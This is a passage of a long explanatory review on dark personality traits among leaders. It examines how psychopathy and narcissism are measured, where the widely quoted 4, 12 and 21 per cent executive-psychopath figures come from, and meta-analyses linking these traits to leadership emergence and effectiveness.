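# Dark Personality Traits among Political and Corporate Leaders

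## What the dark traits are and how they are measured

Dark personality traits are dispositions to pursue one's own ends at other people's expense. Psychologists mostly study four of them: psychopathy, narcissism, Machiavellianism and sadism. In 2002 Delroy Paulhus and Kevin Williams named the first three the "dark triad", and later researchers added sadism to make a "dark tetrad". Many writers believe that bosses, politicians and dictators have more of these traits than everyone else. The evidence for that belief comes from methods that measure different things: managers' answers to questionnaires, historians' ratings of dead presidents, and a few prison-style assessments of executives.

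### Four traits and what they share

Psychopathy combines callousness, manipulation and lack of remorse, usually with impulsive or antisocial conduct. Narcissism here means grandiose narcissism, an inflated and assertive sense of one's own importance with a strong need for admiration. Machiavellianism is a cynical, calculating willingness to manipulate others for gain. Sadism is pleasure in other people's suffering.

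Bosses with different dark traits might dismiss the same employee, a woman who corrected a figure in a meeting, for different reasons. A psychopathic boss wants a smaller wage bill by Friday and gives no thought to what happens to her afterwards. A narcissistic boss cannot bear that she made him look foolish in front of the board. A Machiavellian boss bears her no ill will but wants her post for an ally and uses the meeting as a pretext. A sadistic boss could have sent a letter but calls her in because he wants to see her distress. He is the only one of the four who would not have dismissed her if she would not have suffered.

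Experiments find some of the same differences. According to *Blunted startle reactivity in everyday sadism and psychopathy* (2023), narcissism best predicts aggression after an insult, Machiavellianism best predicts how much effort people put into designing an online scam, and only psychopathy predicts cheating when the risk is high. Only sadism independently predicts willingness to do extra work to hurt an innocent person.

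The traits overlap more in real people than in the four bosses. *Screening for Dark Personalities*, the paper that introduced the Short Dark Tetrad questionnaire, reports that among 660 students every trait correlated positively with every other, at between 0.20 and 0.51. At 0.51, two scales share about a quarter of their variance. Someone who scores high on one trait is therefore likely, but not certain, to score above average on the others.

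Moshagen, Hilbig and Zettler, in *The dark core of personality* (2018), explain the overlap by a single underlying disposition, the "dark factor". This is a tendency to maximise one's own benefit while disregarding, accepting or even seeking harm to others, together with beliefs that justify doing so. In the University of Copenhagen's *Psychologists define 'the dark core of personality'*, Zettler compares it to general intelligence, which psychologists inferred because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. *Using a serious game for a brief assessment of dark personality* (2026) notes the rival view that no new factor is needed, because low scores on honesty-humility or agreeableness, two dimensions of standard personality models, account for the common core better. Some critics also find the word "dark" stigmatising and imprecise. Borráz-León, Rantala and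 Jonason (2025) defend it, arguing in part that it has helped researchers in different disciplines work on the same subject.

If the dark traits share a common core, each must also have something that distinguishes it from the others, and this need not be harmful in itself. *On the (number of) aversive traits it takes to approximate the common core of aversive personality* (2023), for example, treats psychopathy as meanness plus poor self-control. This complicates research on leaders. If a study finds that narcissists rise to the top, the reason may be their selfishness or only their confidence. Unless the study also measured the other dark traits, it may be attributing an effect of psychopathy to narcissism.

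One widely used scheme, the triarchic model, therefore divides psychopathy into three parts. Sutton, Roche and colleagues (2020), in *Can Psychopathy Be Adaptive at Work?*, describe them in roughly these terms:

- **Boldness**: confidence, social assertiveness, emotional resilience and little fear.
- **Meanness**: lack of empathy, contempt for others and a readiness to exploit them or be cruel.
- **Disinhibition**: impulsiveness and lack of restraint, with hostility and mistrust.

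Whether boldness belongs in psychopathy at all is still in dispute.

### Three ways of measuring them

All of these traits are matters of degree, like height, so a percentage of psychopaths is meaningless without a stated cutoff for who counts as one.

Researchers most often decide who counts as a psychopath using the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), the standard instrument in prisons. A trained assessor interviews the person, reads the institutional file, and scores 20 items at 0, 1 or 2 for no evidence, some evidence or pervasive evidence. The total can range from 0 to 40, and the usual cutoff is 30, though some assessors use 25. *Cortical Structure in Relation to Empathy and Psychopathy in 800 Incarcerated Men* (Radecki, Maurer and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for 804 American prisoners. The average was just under 23, and 178 men, or 22 per cent, reached 30. Another 337 fell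 between 20, where the study's low group ended, and 30, where its high group began. Some of those 337 would count as psychopaths under the cutoff of 25.

The checklist's mix of items matters when researchers use it outside prisons. Eight items cover interpersonal and emotional traits such as superficial charm, grandiosity, lying and lack of remorse. Ten cover lifestyle and antisocial conduct, including impulsiveness, irresponsibility and early behaviour problems, and two belong to neither group. A charming, remorseless executive with an orderly life could get full marks on the eight interpersonal and emotional items and the two ungrouped ones and still score only 20. To reach 30, he would need at least half the points available for lifestyle and antisocial conduct.

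The checklist's main weakness as a measure of leaders is that it depends on an interview and an institutional file, and chief executives do not have such files. Assessors also disagree on scores. Olver, Stockdale and colleagues (2020), in *Reliability and Validity of the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised in the Assessment of Risk*, pooled 15 studies of assessments in real cases and found agreement of 0.70, where 1 would be perfect. They also cite American hearings on the detention of sex offenders in which the prosecution's assessors gave scores about three-quarters of a standard deviation higher than the defence's. The paper defends the checklist, and its co-author Robert Hare created the instrument and earns royalties from it, which makes the evidence of disagreement somewhat more credible.

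Self-report questionnaires are far cheaper, and most of the research outside prisons relies on them. The Short Dark Tetrad asks people how far they agree with 28 statements, seven for each trait. To make respondents less defensive, its developers headed the four groups of statements "special", "crafty", "wild" and "mean". Statements about liking to hurt people fitted both sadism and psychopathy, so the developers dropped them and relied on statements about vicarious pleasures, such as watching violent films. A high sadism score may therefore partly reflect a taste in entertainment rather than the cruelty people fear in a tyrant.

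An obvious objection to self-report is that it relies on manipulative people to be candid. Eisenbarth, Carrington and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the relationship between emotional responsiveness and psychopathy across assessment types*, cite evidence that people with psychopathic traits are better than others at faking their answers when they want to make a good impression. They also report that the instruments agree only loosely. Total scores on some questionnaires correlate with the checklist at only 0.29 to 0.44. On the core traits of callousness and manipulation, some studies find that questionnaires and assessors' ratings share less than 3 per cent of their variance. Different psychopathy questionnaires correlate with one another at 0.19 to 0.79. Two studies of "psychopathy in managers" can therefore measure largely different things.

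Very short scales can also fail to distinguish one trait from another. Jones and Paulhus, who published a 27-item measure of the triad in 2014, criticised an earlier questionnaire with only four items per trait because its scales often correlated more strongly with a different trait than with established measures of the intended one.

Some researchers ask a leader's colleagues or subordinates instead of the leader. Sutton and her co-workers wrote a 21-item questionnaire in two versions, one for managers to describe themselves and one for employees to describe their manager. The employee version doesn't depend on the manager being candid, but it does depend on the employee being fair, and someone the manager has just passed over for promotion may not be. The employees in that study were not describing the managers who took part, so the researchers could not check a manager's self-description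 against an employee's description of the same manager.

Presidents and dictators do not fill in questionnaires for psychologists, so researchers use expert ratings, in which scholars or biographers score a public figure they have never examined. These raters may know a great deal about their subject, but they also know how the story ended. Historians may remember the same conduct as bold if they admire a presidency and reckless if they deplore it. If raters' opinion of a leader's record influences how they score the leader's personality, the scores will correlate with the record even where neither the personality nor the record affected the other.

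### What "overrepresented" can mean

The statement that psychopaths are overrepresented among leaders can mean that a larger share of leaders score above some cutoff, that leaders score higher on average, or that the trait is correlated with gaining power. These claims are easy to confuse, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

Take 100 managers and 100 other employees, all with invented scores on a 40-point scale with a cutoff of 30.

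| Group | People scoring 30 | Score of everyone else | Share at the cutoff | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | 4 | 9 | 4% | 9.84 |
| Other employees | 1 | 10 | 1% | 10.20 |

Psychopathy is four times as common among managers here, even though the average manager and the typical manager are both slightly less psychopathic than their employee counterparts. Managers could equally have a higher average score with no psychopaths in either group, as would happen if every manager scored 13 and every employee 10.

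The claim that dark traits help people gain power is about leadership emergence, which means becoming a leader or being seen as one, as distinct from leading well. Suppose the general public averages 10 on a psychopathy scale, a firm's recruits average 8 because it hires carefully, and the recruits who win promotion average 9. High scorers were more likely to be promoted, but the firm's managers are still less psychopathic on average than the public. Whether psychopathic traits are overrepresented among leaders therefore depends on the comparison group, and comparing the same executives with students, prisoners or their own junior staff may give three different answers.

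### Does the diagnosis pick anything out?

In *Psychopathy Unmasked* (2025), the philosopher Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen calls psychopathy a "zombie idea", one that persists even though the evidence has refuted it. On Larsen's reading of research from 1980 to 2024, offenders diagnosed with psychopathy are about as violent as other offenders, and studies have not consistently found that diagnosed offenders lack empathy or self-control. Larsen also says that scientists have yet to document one clear case of a person who fits the whole description.

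The empathy claim rests on a systematic review by Larsen, Sonya McLaren, Stephanie Griffiths and Jarkko Jalava. Palo Alto University's *When Does a Man Become a Monster?* excerpts the review at length. It covered 66 studies of 5,711 people assessed with the checklist or its variants. Of 1,672 statistical results on empathy and the recognition of emotions, 89 per cent showed no significant effect. The reviewers did not combine the results into one estimate because so many studies reported their statistics incompletely or not at all.

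This tally could miss a small deficit in empathy, because the studies averaged fewer than 90 people each, and at that size a true correlation of 0.2 would fail to reach significance more than half the time. It is very unlikely to have missed a large deficit. If small samples were concealing a real effect, the studies with more statistical power should also have produced fewer null results than the weaker ones, but they produced slightly more, 89 per cent against 81.

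Defenders have a better reply, which is that understanding a feeling differs from caring about it. Many of the tests ask people to name the emotion in a face or a voice. *Dissociating cognitive and affective empathy across psychopathy dimensions* (2023) reports that clinicians have long described psychopaths as able to read emotions but unmoved by them, so a normal score on such a test does not show that they care about other people's feelings. Radecki and colleagues found something close to this pattern in 804 prisoners. Men who scored 30 or more for psychopathy reported less concern for others than men who scored 20 or less, while the difference in taking another person's point of view disappeared once the researchers controlled for concern. The sample was large, but the researchers measured concern with a questionnaire, which is a weakness. Eisenbarth and colleagues provide less support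 for the defenders. Across eight studies that used emotional tasks, they found no association between results on the tasks and psychopathy, whether psychopathy was self-reported or rated by an assessor.

In *Why we may be looking at psychopathy all wrong* (2026), the forensic psychologist Ava Green responds to Larsen by accepting the null results but blaming the tests. Green argues that a laboratory task cannot reproduce a quarrel or a chance of personal gain, and that a psychopathic person may have ordinary empathy but switch it off when it gets in the way. Green also argues that traits which vary by degree will never yield clean differences between groups. This account is plausible but hard to test in a laboratory, where psychopathic people may have no reason to switch off their empathy. It will need support from studies of conduct outside the laboratory.

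The two camps disagree less about violence than they seem to. Olver and colleagues, replying to an earlier group of critics, found that checklist scores predict violence and misconduct in institutions moderately well, about as well as tools designed for the purpose. Most of that predictive power came from the items on lifestyle and antisocial conduct. Larsen had already pointed out, in *False-Positives in Psychopathy Assessment* (2018), that a large meta-analysis found no significant link between the personality items and violence. Olver and colleagues do report a small link, and in their own data from 385 men in a maximum-security prison, the personality items were the better predictor. It is therefore unclear how much charm, grandiosity and lack of remorse, the features expected of a psychopath in a boardroom, help to predict violence beyond what a record of bad behaviour already shows.

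If Larsen is right, a count of psychopaths among executives does not measure a distinct condition. Researchers could still ask whether leaders are meaner than other people, or whether mean people get promoted more often. Those questions require only that some people treat others more callously than most do, which is compatible with Larsen's case against the diagnosis.

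## How many executives are psychopaths: the studies behind 4, 12 and 21 per cent

Newspapers and management writers often say that 4, 12 or 21 per cent of executives are psychopaths. The 4 per cent figure comes from a study that used the Psychopathy Checklist with its usual cutoff of 30. The 21 per cent figure comes from a self-report questionnaire, as the 12 per cent figure very probably does too. The 21 per cent figure also depends on a far more lenient cutoff, and journalists have applied it to chief executives, although the study surveyed purchasing and supply professionals.

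### The 203 managers behind the 4 per cent

In *Corporate Psychopathy*, Babiak, Neumann and Hare (2010) found a way to use the checklist on business people, who have no prison file. Babiak was a consultant to seven American companies, ranging in size from 150 employees to more than 40,000. He interviewed 203 people, watched them at work, talked to their bosses, colleagues and subordinates, and read their personnel records, in some cases over two years. The companies had picked all 203 for management development, which is training for staff with management potential. The group included 21 chief executives, presidents and division presidents, 51 vice-presidents, 41 directors, 42 managers or supervisors, and 45 people who managed nobody.

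Eight of the 203 people, or 3.9 per cent, scored 30 or more out of 40, and one other scored between 25 and 29. Most of the group showed few or no psychopathic traits, with 80 per cent scoring between 0 and 3. The average for the whole sample was 3.6, against about 22 for male offenders. The nine highest scorers account for more than a third of all the points in the sample.

Babiak and his co-authors compared these managers with the public. People in the large community samples had taken a shorter screening version of the checklist, scored from 0 to 24, so the researchers multiplied each manager's score by 24/40. On the converted scale, 3 per cent of the managers reached the strict cutoff of 18, against 0.2 per cent of an American community sample. At a looser cutoff of 13, the shares were 5.9 and 1.2 per cent. High scores were therefore more common among the managers, although their average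 was slightly lower than the community's, 2.17 against 2.67.

The fifteenfold difference in the strict comparison comes from only six managers and one member of the public. *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues, 2021) reports that the community sample had 514 members, so 0.2 per cent of it is one person. Chance would not readily produce a difference this large, but the true ratio could be far from fifteen.

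The managers were also more often men (78 per cent, against 38 per cent of the community sample), and psychopathy is more common in men. Sanz-García and colleagues pooled other studies and found rates of 7.9 per cent for men and 2.9 per cent for women. At those rates, the difference in sex would make psychopathy about 1.4 times as common among the managers as in the community sample, which accounts for only a small part of the gap.

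Psychopathy scores did not rise with rank. The correlation was 0.02, effectively zero, and high scorers were no more likely than others to be on a company's list of "high potential" staff. Babiak and colleagues write that most of the nine high scorers held high-ranking executive positions, and they give the ranks of seven: two vice-presidents, two directors, two managers or supervisors, and one in some other management post. Vice-presidents and directors made up 44 per cent of the high scorers (four of nine) and 45 per cent of the whole sample, so high scorers were about as senior as everyone else.

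Fradera (2013) missed this in *Workplace psychopathy*, a digest of a review by the psychologists Sarah Francis Smith and Scott Lilienfeld, and reported that the high scorers tended to hold higher positions. The digest's more important point, that the much-quoted comparison of 3 per cent of managers with 1 per cent of the public rests on a single study, is correct.

The study also cannot provide a rate for chief executives. None of the seven high scorers whose rank is known was a chief executive or president, but the sample included only 21 people at that level, so this is weak evidence that the rate is low. If one in ten chief executives were psychopaths, a random group of 21 would still contain none about one time in nine.

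The companies also had ratings from colleagues and appraisals from bosses for about two-thirds of the participants. People with higher psychopathy scores were rated better for communication (a correlation of 0.33), strategic thinking (0.30) and creativity (0.27). They were rated worse for management style (-0.49) and much worse for being a team player (-0.71), and their bosses appraised their performance as poorer (-0.41). Even so, some of the highest scorers were on high-potential lists. Babiak and colleagues conclude that such people impress decision-makers with charm and fluency, which outweigh a poor record. But during the study, the companies disciplined two of the high scorers and put them on probation, and both responded with legal action.

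The link with poor teamwork is probably weaker than the reported correlation of -0.71. Babiak collected the ratings separately from his own psychopathy scores, but he based those scores partly on conversations with each person's boss, colleagues and subordinates, the same kinds of people who filled in the ratings and appraisals. Colleagues who disliked a manager could have both raised his psychopathy score and lowered his teamwork rating. Dislike is a harder way to explain the link with good communication, since people seldom praise the presentations of a colleague they resent.

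### How reliable the 4 per cent is

The 203 managers came from companies that had hired Babiak as a consultant and trusted him enough to open their files, and which had chosen these managers for development. Part of his work was to help teams whose morale and cohesion had fallen, so he may have met a higher share of difficult people than the average company employs. This may have raised the figure, though nobody can say by how much. The 95 per cent confidence interval around eight psychopaths in 203 managers, about 2 to 8 per cent, assumes a random sample and so doesn't account for this selection.

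A greater weakness is that Babiak scored everyone himself. He discussed some of the scores with Robert Hare, the checklist's creator, but no one else rated the same people independently. Assessors in real cases agree only moderately, and we can't check how closely another would have agreed with Babiak. He and Hare had also written a popular book about psychopaths at work, *Snakes in Suits*, and were about to publish a screening instrument for companies, a kind of tool the paper recommends in its conclusion. This makes a second rater more desirable, though it does not show that Babiak's scores were too high.

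The paper cites the consistency of the scores as evidence of their reliability, since people who scored high on one item tended strongly to score high on the others. But a single assessor would produce the same consistency if he decided early on that someone was a psychopath and then marked him up on everything. The spread of scores gives some reason to suspect that this happened. Where a trait varies by degree, people who narrowly miss a high cutoff should usually outnumber those who pass it. Among the American prisoners whom Radecki and colleagues studied, nearly twice as many scored between 20 and 30 as scored 30 or more. Among Babiak's managers, only about four scored between 22 and 30, and eight scored 30 or more. Either corporate psychopaths are an unusually distinct group or Babiak sorted people into types as he scored them.

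Babiak also left out two of the checklist's 20 items, on criminal versatility and on breaking the terms of a conditional release, because they did not apply to his managers. He scaled the scores on the remaining 18 items up to the full 40 points. The checklist's manual allows this, but the adjustment assumes that people would have scored about as high on the missing items as on the rest. An executive with no criminal record would probably have scored zero on both.

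The difference matters because many of the high scorers were close to the cutoff. A scaled score of 30 represents 27 points awarded, and a scaled score of 33 represents 30. Only three people scored 33 or 34. If the missing items had counted as zeros, three of the 203 would have reached the cutoff instead of eight, and the headline figure would have been 1.5 per cent. Counting them as zeros is harsher, since nobody can break the terms of a release without first having been in custody. The study suggests that between 1.5 and 4 per cent of these managers met the standard that assessors apply to prisoners, provided that Babiak judged them correctly.

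The paper also contains a discrepancy. The strict cutoff of 30 on the 40-point scale converts to exactly 18 on the 24-point scale, so the same eight people should have passed it on both. But 3 per cent of 203 is six people, and Babiak and colleagues do not account for the other two.

### How a survey of buyers became "one in five CEOs"

In September 2016 the forensic psychologist Nathan Brooks, then finishing a doctorate at Bond University in Australia, spoke at a psychology congress in Melbourne. The Australian Psychological Society's press release for the congress, *Corporate psychopaths common and can wreak havoc in business, researcher says*, reported that 21 per cent of 261 professionals in supply-chain management had "clinically significant" levels of psychopathic traits. It called this share comparable to that in prisons. Within weeks CBS News' *Where the psychopaths are* reported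 that as many as one in five corporate executives were psychopaths, under a headline that placed them in "the CEO office".

The survey appeared in a chapter by Fritzon, Bailey and colleagues in the book *Problem personalities in the workplace*. The chapter's purpose was to develop a new questionnaire for detecting psychopathic traits in business, and the count of psychopaths was a by-product. Fritzon, Brooks and Croom (2020), in *Corporate Psychopathy*, a book that shares its main title with Babiak's article, describe the participants as 161 men and 100 women from the supply-chain industry. About 84 per cent were managers, senior executives or owners, and the rest were buyers or senior buyers. The group was fairly senior, but the breakdown does not show how many, if any, were chief executives.

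Accounts differ on where these people worked. CBS News calls them senior American executives. Sanz-García and colleagues, who tabulated the study for a meta-analysis, say they belonged to an Australian organisation. *Is Procurement Full Of Psychopaths?*, an article on Procurious, a website for purchasing staff, describes a global survey. Sanz-García and colleagues are the most reliable source because they set out to record each study's sample and also give the participants' ages and sex. An Australian professional body could have members abroad, which would also fit the description of a global survey. Australia is therefore the most likely answer, though not a certain one. The American label has the weakest support because CBS relied on a newspaper story.

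The retraction of a related paper, which some sceptics cite as a reason to dismiss the 21 per cent, had nothing to do with the data. According to Retraction Watch, a website that tracks withdrawn research, the paper was a review article by Brooks and his supervisor, Katarina Fritzon, published the week after the talk. A doctoral student at another university complained that some of its sentences resembled her thesis. Fritzon had examined that thesis while also reading Brooks's draft. She said that she had mixed up pages from the two and paraphrased the wrong one, and that Brooks had done nothing wrong. The retraction did not affect the survey of 261 people, which was published separately.

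The main problem with the 21 per cent figure is the cutoff. The participants filled in the Psychopathic Personality Inventory-Revised, a self-report questionnaire, and the researchers counted anyone who scored at least one and a half standard deviations above the average of the questionnaire's reference group. If scores follow a bell curve, 6.7 per cent of the reference group would score that high. The 21 per cent should therefore be compared with about 7 per cent, not the 1 per cent that the press release and CBS News gave for the general population.

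Even 7 per cent may be too low a baseline. Brooks gave the same questionnaire to three other groups, which he recruited for his doctoral thesis, *Understanding the Manifestation of Psychopathic Personality Characteristics Across Populations* (Brooks, 2017). The thesis describes who they were, and *Criminal and Noncriminal Psychopathy* (Brooks, Fritzon and colleagues, 2020) reports how many people in each group passed the same cutoff.

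| Group | People | Number over the cutoff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain professionals | 261 | 55 | 21.1% |
| Community sample | 115 | 21 | 18.3% |
| Working professionals and business students | 60 | 7 | 11.7% |
| Offenders on probation or parole | 44 | 4 | 9.1% |

The supply-chain professionals barely differ from the community sample, and chance could easily account for the gap. The offenders had the lowest rate. A sample of only 44 offenders is too small to show that they are less psychopathic than the professionals, but the result does show that passing this cutoff is a poor sign of the condition that assessors diagnose in prisons. The press release compared people who passed a lenient questionnaire cutoff with prisoners who had scored 30 on the checklist.

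The checklist cutoff of 30 is about one standard deviation above the average for male offenders, while the questionnaire cutoff is one and a half standard deviations above the average for an ordinary reference group. People can pass the questionnaire cutoff without a record of bad behaviour, and the questionnaire also gives points for boldness, which many psychologists do not regard as harmful.

A lenient cutoff also turns a modest difference in averages into an alarming percentage. If a group had the same spread of scores as the reference group but an average seven-tenths of a standard deviation higher, 21 per cent of its members would pass. This could happen without any distinct type of person in the group, if everyone in it were somewhat more confident or selfish than the people in the reference group.

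The choice of cutoff also makes a large difference. Only 2.3 per cent of the reference group would score more than two standard deviations above the mean. Brooks and colleagues describe a 2014 study by Howe and others that applied this stricter cutoff to 55 people in New York's financial industry. Four of them, or 7.3 per cent, scored above it. That is about three times the expected share, roughly the same ratio as 21 per cent to 7 per cent, but four people are too few to establish the ratio. Total scores did not differ by corporate rank.

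### Where the 12 per cent comes from

The 12 per cent figure is less well documented. Simon Croom, a professor of supply-chain management at the University of San Diego and one of the researchers behind the 261-person survey, popularised it in a *Fortune* opinion article, *12% of corporate leaders are psychopaths* (Croom, 2021). He writes that he and his colleagues found "a range of psychopathic traits" in 12 per cent of corporate senior leadership, but he does not name the study. The headline is also inaccurate, because people can display some psychopathic traits without being psychopaths.

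The 12 per cent figure probably comes from a master's thesis in psychology that Croom submitted to the University of Liverpool in 2017, which is the source Fritzon and colleagues give in their 2020 book. The thesis compared supply executives with general business executives, using the same questionnaire as the survey of 261 people. Croom also says that psychopathy is up to 12 times more common in senior management than in the general population. That multiple comes from dividing a rate from the questionnaire by the 1 per cent usually given for the public, which is Hare's estimate. This is the same mistake as comparing 21 per cent with 1 per cent.

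Croom, Fritzon and Brooks (2021), in *Personality differences and buyer-supplier relationships*, studied two samples of executives, one made up entirely of procurement staff. They found more psychopathic traits than the few earlier corporate studies had, slightly higher levels in men than in women, and a significant relationship between psychopathy and seniority. Babiak found no such relationship, but both results can be right because the instruments measure different things. The questionnaire used in the 2021 study counts boldness towards the psychopathy score, so scores could rise with rank even if callousness did not.

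### How common psychopathy is in everyone else

Claims that executives are more psychopathic than other people depend on how common psychopathy is among other people. Sanz-García and colleagues searched for every published study that had counted psychopaths among adults outside prisons and clinics. They found 15, covering 16 samples and 11,497 people. The rates ranged from 0 to 21 per cent, with the highest in the supply-chain survey. The pooled estimate was 4.5 per cent, with a confidence interval of 1.6 to 7.9 per cent.

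The 4.5 per cent average is hard to interpret because the 15 studies used different criteria for counting someone as a psychopath. Some used the checklist or its screening version. Two surveys of students counted anyone who scored 3 or more on at least eight of 16 statements. Others used a statistical program to sort people into clusters and counted those in the cluster that looked most psychopathic. The meta-analysts calculated that chance explained less than 3 per cent of the variation between samples. The average therefore depends on the mix of methods the researchers used.

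Breaking the studies down by instrument and by type of sample is more informative, although the intervals are wide.

| Studies pooled | Estimated rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 samples | 4.5% | 1.6 to 7.9% |
| Checklist or its screening version | 1.2% | 0 to 3.7% |
| Other instruments | 5.4% | 1.9 to 9.5% |
| Community samples | 1.9% | 0 to 5.0% |
| University students | 8.1% | 5.7 to 10.6% |
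| Organisations | 12.9% | 3.2 to 24.7% |

The 12.9 per cent in the last row is weaker evidence that some workplaces have many psychopaths than it first appears. It comes from three studies of 668 people in total: Babiak's managers, the supply-chain professionals and 204 employees of an Australian advertising agency. Just under a tenth of the agency employees were senior managers and nearly half were low-level staff, so the 12.9 per cent is not a rate for leaders. It is mostly an average of one low figure from the checklist and higher ones from questionnaires, and its closeness to Croom's 12 per cent is a coincidence.

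The meta-analysts tried to separate the effect of the instrument from that of the sample by putting both into one statistical model. Organisations still had significantly higher rates, while the effect of the instrument fell just short of significance. This is the best evidence in the meta-analysis that the workplace itself matters, but it is weak. The model included only 16 samples, three of them from organisations, and it treated all instruments other than the checklist as one kind, although their cutoffs differed greatly. The same analysis found university students to be significantly more psychopathic than other people. Students may really be more psychopathic, but it seems likelier that researchers who survey them tend to choose lenient definitions.

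Sanz-García and colleagues estimate that 4.5 per cent of the general population are psychopaths, but add that the rate may be only 1.2 per cent when assessors use the checklist. The checklist figure is an imperfect baseline for Babiak's managers because they are one of the samples behind it, and without them it would be lower. Another of the checklist samples, of 224 Canadian men, excluded anyone with antisocial personality disorder, which overlaps heavily with psychopathy, and this will have pushed the estimate down. The true rate in the community at a cutoff of 30 is probably well under 1 per cent, so even the stricter count of Babiak's managers, 1.5 per cent, could be above average. Among prisoners in the North American samples that the checklist's manual uses as its norms, the rates were 15.7 per cent for men and 10.3 per cent for women, so executives measured the same way are far closer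 to the public than to prison inmates.

### Which professions score highest

Nearly all lists of the "most psychopathic professions" come from a ranking that the psychologist Kevin Dutton published in his 2012 book *The Wisdom of Psychopaths*. According to Sanz-García and colleagues, Dutton put a self-report psychopathy scale online, and 5,400 people filled it in and gave their occupation. Chief executives scored highest in the United Kingdom, followed by lawyers, people in radio and television, salespeople, surgeons, journalists, priests, police officers, chefs and civil servants. The ten lowest-scoring occupations included care workers, nurses, therapists, teachers, doctors and accountants.

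This is the only one of these studies to single out chief executives, but it does not give the percentage who are psychopaths. A ranking by level of traits shows who scored higher, but not by how much or whether anyone would have reached a clinical cutoff. The respondents chose to take part, and nobody checked whether those who said they ran a company did. A self-described chief executive in an anonymous online survey may run a multinational or a one-person firm, and grandiose people may be more likely than most to claim the title.

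A second online survey, which Lilienfeld, Dutton and others published in 2014, is less prone to this problem because it covered management in general. Among more than 3,300 people, managers reported more psychopathic traits than non-managers, and so did people in dangerous jobs such as policing, firefighting and mining. The researchers used a short form of the questionnaire that produced the 21 per cent figure, and it also counts boldness towards the score, so a firefighter could score above average for being hard to frighten.

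## Whether psychopathic and narcissistic people become leaders in ordinary organisations

Because counts of psychopaths depend heavily on the cutoff, most organisational psychologists instead give everyone a score and calculate how closely the scores correlate with becoming a leader or leading well. Two meta-analyses, one on psychopathy and one on narcissism, pool many of these correlations. Both find that high scorers are slightly more likely to emerge as leaders, but the psychopathy studies measured emergence by the posts people held, whereas the narcissism studies mostly measured it by the impression people made on others in short exercises.

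### Psychopathy and promotion

In *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (2019), Landay, Harms and Crede pooled 92 independent samples. They found that psychopathic tendencies had a weak positive correlation with leadership emergence and a weak negative correlation with leadership effectiveness. They also found a moderate negative correlation with transformational leadership, a style in which leaders inspire their staff and attend to them as individuals.

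Psychologists usually call a correlation of about 0.1 weak and one of about 0.3 moderate. If psychopathy and progress up the ranks correlated at 0.1 in a large firm, about 53 per cent of the more psychopathic half of the staff would be in the upper half for progress, compared with 47 per cent of the less psychopathic half.

The link between psychopathy and leadership emergence also depends on how emergence is measured. *Motivation to Lead as Mediator of Relations Between the Dark Triad* (Kennedy, Chan and colleagues, 2021) found that it held for rank, speed of promotion and number of leadership posts held. When peers rated leadership potential, the correlation was slightly negative and not statistically significant. Psychopathic people therefore do a little better in their careers than their colleagues' ratings would suggest. They may impress the superiors who decide on promotions, or they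 may simply apply for more posts. A correlation between personality and rank also doesn't show which came first.

Iowa State University (2018) presented the meta-analysis as a rebuttal of headlines such as "1 in 5 CEOs is a psychopath". The headlines deserve scepticism, but a weak correlation cannot refute them. Very high scorers were overrepresented among Babiak's managers even though the managers' average score was not raised. A small advantage could also matter more at the very top, where people have come through many rounds of selection.

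### Men and women

Landay and colleagues found a link between psychopathic tendencies and becoming a leader among men, but almost none among women. The sexes differed more in how effective they were rated as leaders, with more psychopathic men rated slightly better and more psychopathic women rated worse. Analysing men and women together partly hides both differences.

Peter Harms, one of the researchers, told Iowa State University that "men are getting away with it". This is too strong, because psychopathic men also scored worse on transformational leadership. In a summary for general readers, Landay and Harms likewise describe a double standard that rewards men and punishes women for the same behaviour.

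A double standard is a plausible explanation, but the meta-analysis compared ratings of different people and did not hold their behaviour constant. Women and men with the same psychopathy score may behave differently at work, or may hold jobs where the same behaviour is more or less damaging. Some of the effectiveness ratings were also self-reports, which reveal little about how other people treat either sex. An experiment in which raters judged identical conduct by a man and a woman would test the double standard more directly.

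### Narcissism and first impressions

Grijalva, Harms and colleagues (2015), in *Narcissism and Leadership*, found a somewhat clearer link between narcissism and emerging as a leader. The average correlation was 0.12, or 0.16 after they corrected for measurement error in the questionnaires and ratings. The corrected figure did not change when they removed unpublished studies by one of the paper's authors.

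The corrected results vary with how long the raters had known the person and, for effectiveness, with who did the rating.

| Outcome | Samples | People | Correlation with narcissism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence, all raters | 18 | 3,131 | 0.16 |
| Emergence, raters who had known the person under a week | 13 | 2,283 | 0.18 |
| Emergence, raters who had known the person a week or more | 5 | 848 | 0.09 |
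| Effectiveness, rated by supervisors | 19 | 3,390 | 0.04 |
| Effectiveness, rated by peers | 8 | 1,523 | 0.02 |
| Effectiveness, rated by subordinates | 10 | 1,697 | 0.12 |
| Effectiveness, rated by the leaders themselves | 11 | 1,941 | 0.29 |

Narcissistic leaders think they lead well, but their supervisors and peers see little difference between them and other leaders. Grijalva and colleagues conclude that narcissism is unrelated to observers' ratings of leaders' effectiveness. In their own figures, however, subordinates rated narcissistic leaders slightly higher, and the confidence interval excludes zero.

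These studies usually measured emergence through ratings rather than by whether someone got a job. People were rated on their leadership potential, or were rated after a group discussion with no appointed leader or after exercises at an assessment centre, where employers watch candidates perform set tasks. Twelve of the 18 samples were undergraduates, among whom the correlation was 0.17, compared with 0.12 among working adults. The result is therefore good evidence that narcissists make a strong first impression, but much weaker evidence that they rise through a company whose managers have known them for years.

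The good first impression that narcissists make tends to fade. Grijalva and colleagues describe a 1998 study by Paulhus in which groups met for discussions over several weeks. Members described the narcissists as confident, entertaining and attractive after the first meeting, but as hostile, arrogant and cold by the end. Schyns, Braun and Wisse (2019), in *Dark Personalities in the Workplace*, cite a later study in which the link between narcissism and peers' ratings of leadership eventually turned negative. The meta-analysis by Grijalva and colleagues is less conclusive, because the confidence intervals for short and longer acquaintance overlap.

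First impressions still matter when employers choose leaders from among strangers. In one study of managers in a leaderless discussion, even independent experts with at least 20 hours of training saw narcissists as leaders. A doctoral thesis, *The Dark Side of Getting Ahead* (Kennedy, 2016), found that assessment-centre ratings rose steadily with dark traits, but job performance did not. Among candidates with strong dark traits, those who did better at the assessment centre later had worse working relationships. A firm that relies on a day of assessment exercises may therefore choose people who will work badly with their colleagues.

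### What "accounted for by extraversion" means

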